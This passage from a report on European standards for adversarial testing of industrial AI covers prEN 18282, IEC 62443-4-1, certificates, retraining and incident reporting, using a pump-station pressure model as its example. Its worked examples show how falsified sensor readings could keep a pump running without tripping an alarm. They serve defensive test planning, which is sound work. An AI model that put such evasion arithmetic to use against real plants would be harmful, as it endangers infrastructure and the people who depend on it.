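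The contents list follows much the same order as a plant test. A provider first describes the system's circumstances, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, chooses measures, tests them and documents the result. Clause 11, on testing, has separate parts on poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-team tests. The part on adversarial attacks covers choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Another part covers which events in a system's life call for testing, and the last covers acceptance criteria.

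The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits an image with a few altered pixels but could cause trouble in plants. An intruder who subtracts 3 bar from one sensor's reading makes a large change, so a provider could argue that this attack isn't an adversarial example. Plant testers should use the draft's definition of model evasion, which is broader and doesn't mention size. Otherwise, a test could leave out the easiest attack on the pump station.

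The draft also lets providers use another measure, justified in the technical documentation, when a technique isn't reasonably attainable for a type of system. This is sensible for a small controller that can't run a large detector beside its model. But providers could also use it as an excuse to skip an expensive test, so inspectors should read the written justification first.

CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft to its members for public enquiry on 7 May 2026. Enquiries normally last twelve weeks, so this one would end around 30 July. A June copy of the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed the draft as not harmonised and at stage 40.20, submission to enquiry, with publication forecast for 12 January 2027. Even after publication, the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

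CEN-CENELEC may publish the AI standards faster than usual. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets members skip the final vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, the first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out, so testers shouldn't rely on it alone to decide which attacks to run.

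In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The draft on robustness

The European draft on robustness is much less advanced, and its number has changed. DIN, the German standards institute, originally listed accuracy and robustness together as prEN 18229-2 in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists that number for a part on transparency. Accuracy has become Part 4 and robustness Part 5, and DIN began its project for Part 5 on 4 August 2026.

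Some documents still use the old number. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, offers a non-binding robustness guide for use until harmonised standards arrive. The guide refers to prEN 18229-2 as the draft on accuracy and robustness. DIN also kept the old title for a version whose summary describes transparency. A contract that requires "prEN 18229-2" should therefore also give the title and date.

According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 1, on logging, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, but the robustness part is still a project with a planned number. The delay affects adversarial testing less than the title suggests, because the AI Act uses "robustness" narrowly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission requested separate standards for robustness and cybersecurity. Part 5 will probably matter most for tests with drifting sensors and missing data,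 and prEN 18282 for tests with an intruder.

Manufacturers that use the Cyber Resilience Act to show compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 need a different set of standards. The first appeared on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). A third group of documents, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, could confuse buyers because its subject is so similar. ETSI has published EN 304 223, on baseline security for AI, and is developing a specification for assessing conformity with it (techUK, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*), but the Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC.

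### AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. The relief valve at the pump station is a conventional protection. If engineers replaced it with a learned model that decided when to open a valve, the AI would be inside the safety function and would need far stronger evidence.

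TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into three classes. For Class I, engineers can use existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but additional methods can cover what they miss. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. A small soft sensor with a proved bound over its whole operating range might qualify for Class II, while a large vision model would be much harder to place there.

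The report also distinguishes AI that can affect a safety function indirectly from AI that can't affect it at all. The pump station's model has no connection to the relief valve, but an intruder can use the model's errors to make the valve open more often. An assessor who looks only at the wiring could miss this indirect effect.

TR 5469 is a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements, as the certification company Nemko Digital explains. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to follow it. Part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses, to be applied together with existing functional-safety standards (DIN's *Artificial intelligence*). In its project description, BSI, the British standards body, promises "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, which sounds more like a reminder to consider attackers than a detailed attack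 procedure. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

### What IEC 62443-4-1 adds

IEC 62443-4-1 covers how a maker develops secure products for industrial control. It requires tests of the product's security functions and of its defences against the threats in the maker's threat model, as well as vulnerability searches and penetration tests. It also requires some independence between testers and developers, which is especially useful where the AI Act lets a provider assess itself.

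The threat model determines whether adversarial testing is required. A maker that lists a falsified pressure reading as a threat must test whether its defence works. If the maker omits that threat, an auditor could approve a thorough test programme that never tests the AI model. The usual vulnerability testing, which includes sending malformed or random data to the product, doesn't fill this gap. Such data is good at finding crashes but, like random sensor errors, can easily miss a harmful combination of valid readings.

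Thermos (2026), in *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, proposes using the IEC 62443 series as a base and adding AI-specific tests, including tests for manipulated inputs, compromised model files and changes by suppliers. He writes for a security company, which has an interest in more testing, but the proposal fits the standard well. A plant that already divides its network into zones can put the training data and model store in one of them.

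In *Cybersecurity Testing for Industry 4.0*, Ndiaye, Kirdan and Waedt (2024) gradually poisoned selected inputs of a fault detector in a simulated water-treatment and distribution plant and showed how this affected the detector's performance. They treated the attack as a validation step in a secure development process. The work was a proof of concept on a simulator, but it shows how a team could add such a test to a process it already has.

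### No number to pass

No standard in this group offers a plant tester a simple numerical limit for adversarial attacks, and the drafts don't promise one.

| Document | Status in the second half of 2026 | Help with a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Draft after public enquiry | Has a part on acceptance criteria; a number for every type of system is unlikely |
| EN 18229, Part 5 | Project | Scope general, for all sectors |
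| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published | Guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation | Methods and requirements for safety functions |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Published | Requires tests, sets no attack success rate |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published | Formal methods, no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | Statistical methods |

The estimate for prEN 18282 is based partly on its contents list, in which the acceptance criteria share a single page with four other headings. That leaves little room for separate limits for each kind of system that can be high-risk, such as pressure models and exam-marking software. According to its scope, the last draft in the table, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, will provide a methodology.

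*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a single numerical limit for all systems would make little sense, because robustness depends on which aspect of performance has to stay stable, what disturbs it and where the system operates. For example, a limit of 0.5 bar may be strict for a water main and irrelevant for a steam boiler. The paper proposes layered standards, with stable general rules and more specific ones for each kind of use. It criticises the planned AI Act standards for stopping at the general layer.

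There is also a good argument for putting numerical limits in a standard, because without them a provider can choose an attack budget that its model happens to withstand, and a non-expert buyer can't compare two suppliers' results. A standard for one narrow use could avoid most of the problems with setting such limits. For pressure models in water mains, it could require the pump to stop whenever the true pressure exceeds a stated limit, even if any one sensor gives a false reading anywhere in its range. An engineer could derive that limit from the pipe's pressure rating.

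Until such standards exist, the provider has to set its own threshold and explain it. The explanation should start from the physical damage that the plant can't accept. A threshold such as "the attack success rate must stay below 5%" is hard to defend if the attacks that still succeed are the ones that burst the main.

### What a certificate covers

Many certificates that a supplier can show for an industrial AI product concern something other than the model's resistance to attack.

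| Document | What the assessor examines | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities, records and audits | The behaviour of any particular model |
| Process certificate under IEC 62443-4-1 | How the maker designs, tests and updates products | Which attacks this model withstands |
| Component certificate under IEC 62443-4-2 | Functions such as login control and integrity checks | False readings from a compromised sensor |
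| Functional-safety certificate under IEC 61508 | Failure rates, architecture and protection against design errors | Resistance to an optimised search for harmful inputs |
| Declaration after internal control | The provider's own evidence | Independent review |

In 2016, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified Siemens's process for developing automation and drive products, based on IEC 62443-4-1, which was then still a draft. Such a certificate is useful to a buyer because a maker with an orderly process is more likely to find and repair weaknesses. But it does not show how many sensors an intruder must falsify to fool one of the maker's models.

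The same applies to EN 18286, the AI Act's standard for quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), and the Luxembourg standards portal Portail Qualité lists it as published. A company could follow the standard carefully and still sell a model that fails when given one false reading, although its records would make it easier to find out who had approved the model.

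A buyer who receives a certificate for an AI safety function should ask for the assessment report behind it. The report should identify the model file, the assumed attacker, the perturbation budget and the people who ran the attacks. If it covers only a management system or a development site, the buyer still needs a robustness test. The buyer should also ask which changes invalidate the certificate, because an update can replace the assessed model within weeks.

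### How a small change can undo a result

Suppose engineers retrain the pump station's model on newer records, and its weights change from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The new weights still sum to 1, so with correct readings the estimate is as accurate as before and an ordinary acceptance test shows no difference. But at a true pressure of 8.5 bar, an intruder who controls the first sensor now has to subtract only a little over 1.0 bar to keep the pump running, compared with 1.25 bar under the old weights.

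A change in the plant can have a larger effect, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the old weights are still in use and an electrician connects the first two sensors to a shared gateway. An intruder on the gateway can lower both readings by 0.72 bar. The estimate then falls by 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.504 bar, to just under 8.0, and the pump keeps running. The comparison alarm sounds only if a reading differs from the average of the other three by 0.6 bar, and here no reading differs by more than 0.48. Before the change, an intruder on one sensor couldn't keep the pump running without setting off that alarm.

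A new recipe can move a factory's process to temperatures and flows that the tester never tried. A system that passed an earlier test may fail against a newly published attack, even if nothing in the plant has changed. Many engineers would notice that a model had been retrained and order a test, but they can easily miss a rewired cable or a conference paper describing a new attack. Somebody at the plant should be responsible for watching for both.

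### When the law requires a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or changes the system's intended purpose. An operator that makes such a modification becomes the provider and is responsible for the new assessment.

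A provider that expects to retrain its model can plan for this. At the pump station, the first assessment could allow any new weights that are positive, add up to 1 and never exceed 0.45. At 8.5 bar, an intruder who controls one sensor would then have to subtract more than 0.5/0.45 = 1.11 bar from its reading. The provider can prove this once for all permitted versions. For a neural network, the provider could specify the attacks that every new version must withstand and the result it must reach. A statement that the provider "will retrain as needed" would probably not count as planning.

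The rewired sensors are a harder case because, if the gateway isn't part of the AI system, the electrician may not have modified the system in the legal sense, even though it is now less resistant to attack. Either way, a retest is necessary for technical reasons. A new attack also makes a retest necessary, even though it doesn't modify the system. If the attack shows that the system no longer meets Article 15, the provider must correct, disable or withdraw it.

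The European Union exempts systems sold before the AI Act's deadlines until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Retraining can change every weight in a network without changing its structure, and the Omnibus doesn't settle whether this counts as a design change. A maker who wants to keep the exemption after retraining has a better case if a retest shows that the new version resists attacks at least as well as the old one.

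### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its life. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for critical infrastructure begin. Providers that wait for the guidance will have little time to arrange access to an operator's data.

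Monitoring only the model's inputs can miss an attack designed to look normal, so the plan should include a measurement that the intruder can't easily reach. At the pump station, a technician could compare the estimate with a mechanical gauge every week. The plan should also cover missing readings, unusual alarms, manual interventions and a regular check that the controller still runs the tested file.

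Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, which include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

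These rules leave out many near misses. If an intruder keeps the pump running but the relief valve opens in time, there may be no serious incident to report under the AI Act, although other water companies would benefit greatly from hearing about it. Other laws may cover the case. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Operators covered by the NIS2 Directive must give an early warning of a significant incident within the same time.

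Retraining the model immediately after an attack can destroy evidence. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation before it has informed the authorities. Before making any changes, it should save the model file, settings, logs and sensor records. Meanwhile, operators can run the plant on its conventional controller or by hand.

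### A workable retest schedule

The following schedule is a proposal for a model whose failure could injure somebody or interrupt an essential supply. No law prescribes its intervals. When CEN-CENELEC publishes the final version of prEN 18282, operators should compare the schedule with the standard's list of events that call for testing.

| Event | What to test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Saved attacks, a new white-box search and any earlier proof | Before the new version controls anything |
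| New filter, alarm limit or controller hardware | Complete system, including performance on clean data | Before use |
| Moved, replaced or rewired sensor | Signal paths, then attacks on all sensors that share a link | Before automatic operation resumes |
| New recipe, product or water source | Attacks on plant states from the new operating mode | In simulation first, then with early plant records |
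| New published attack | Whether the assumed attacker could use it; if so, a trial on a copy | Within a month |
| Model moves from giving advice to controlling equipment | Closed-loop runs with and without protection | Before the handover |
| Changed trip, valve or other protection | The worst known attack sequences and the safety case | Before restart |
| Suspected attack | Replay of the recorded readings, then a search for similar attacks | As soon as the evidence is safe |
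| No other event for a year | New search by somebody who didn't run the last one | Every year |

The row on the change from advice to control follows Thermos, who wants stronger evidence each time a model gets more authority. The model file may stay the same when this happens, so a schedule that requires retesting only after software changes would not trigger a retest.

Rerunning saved attacks takes little effort but isn't a sufficient retest, because engineers may have fixed the model against exactly those attacks, and a new version can fail in a different place. The tester should withhold some attacks from the development team and run a new search for failures on every version that will control equipment.

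The retesting schedule also has to match the pace of retraining. If a full test takes six weeks, an operator can't retrain every month and test every version fully. It can retrain less often, or automate a short test for planned updates and keep the full one for larger changes and the annual review. The operator should measure how long the attacks take before it agrees to an update schedule.

Before each retest, the operator and the provider should agree on what to do if the model fails. If a planned update fails, the simplest option is to keep the old version running. If a new attack also defeats the old version, the plant needs another fallback, such as conventional control with a lower pressure limit. Somebody on shift must have the authority to switch to that fallback without waiting for the provider.
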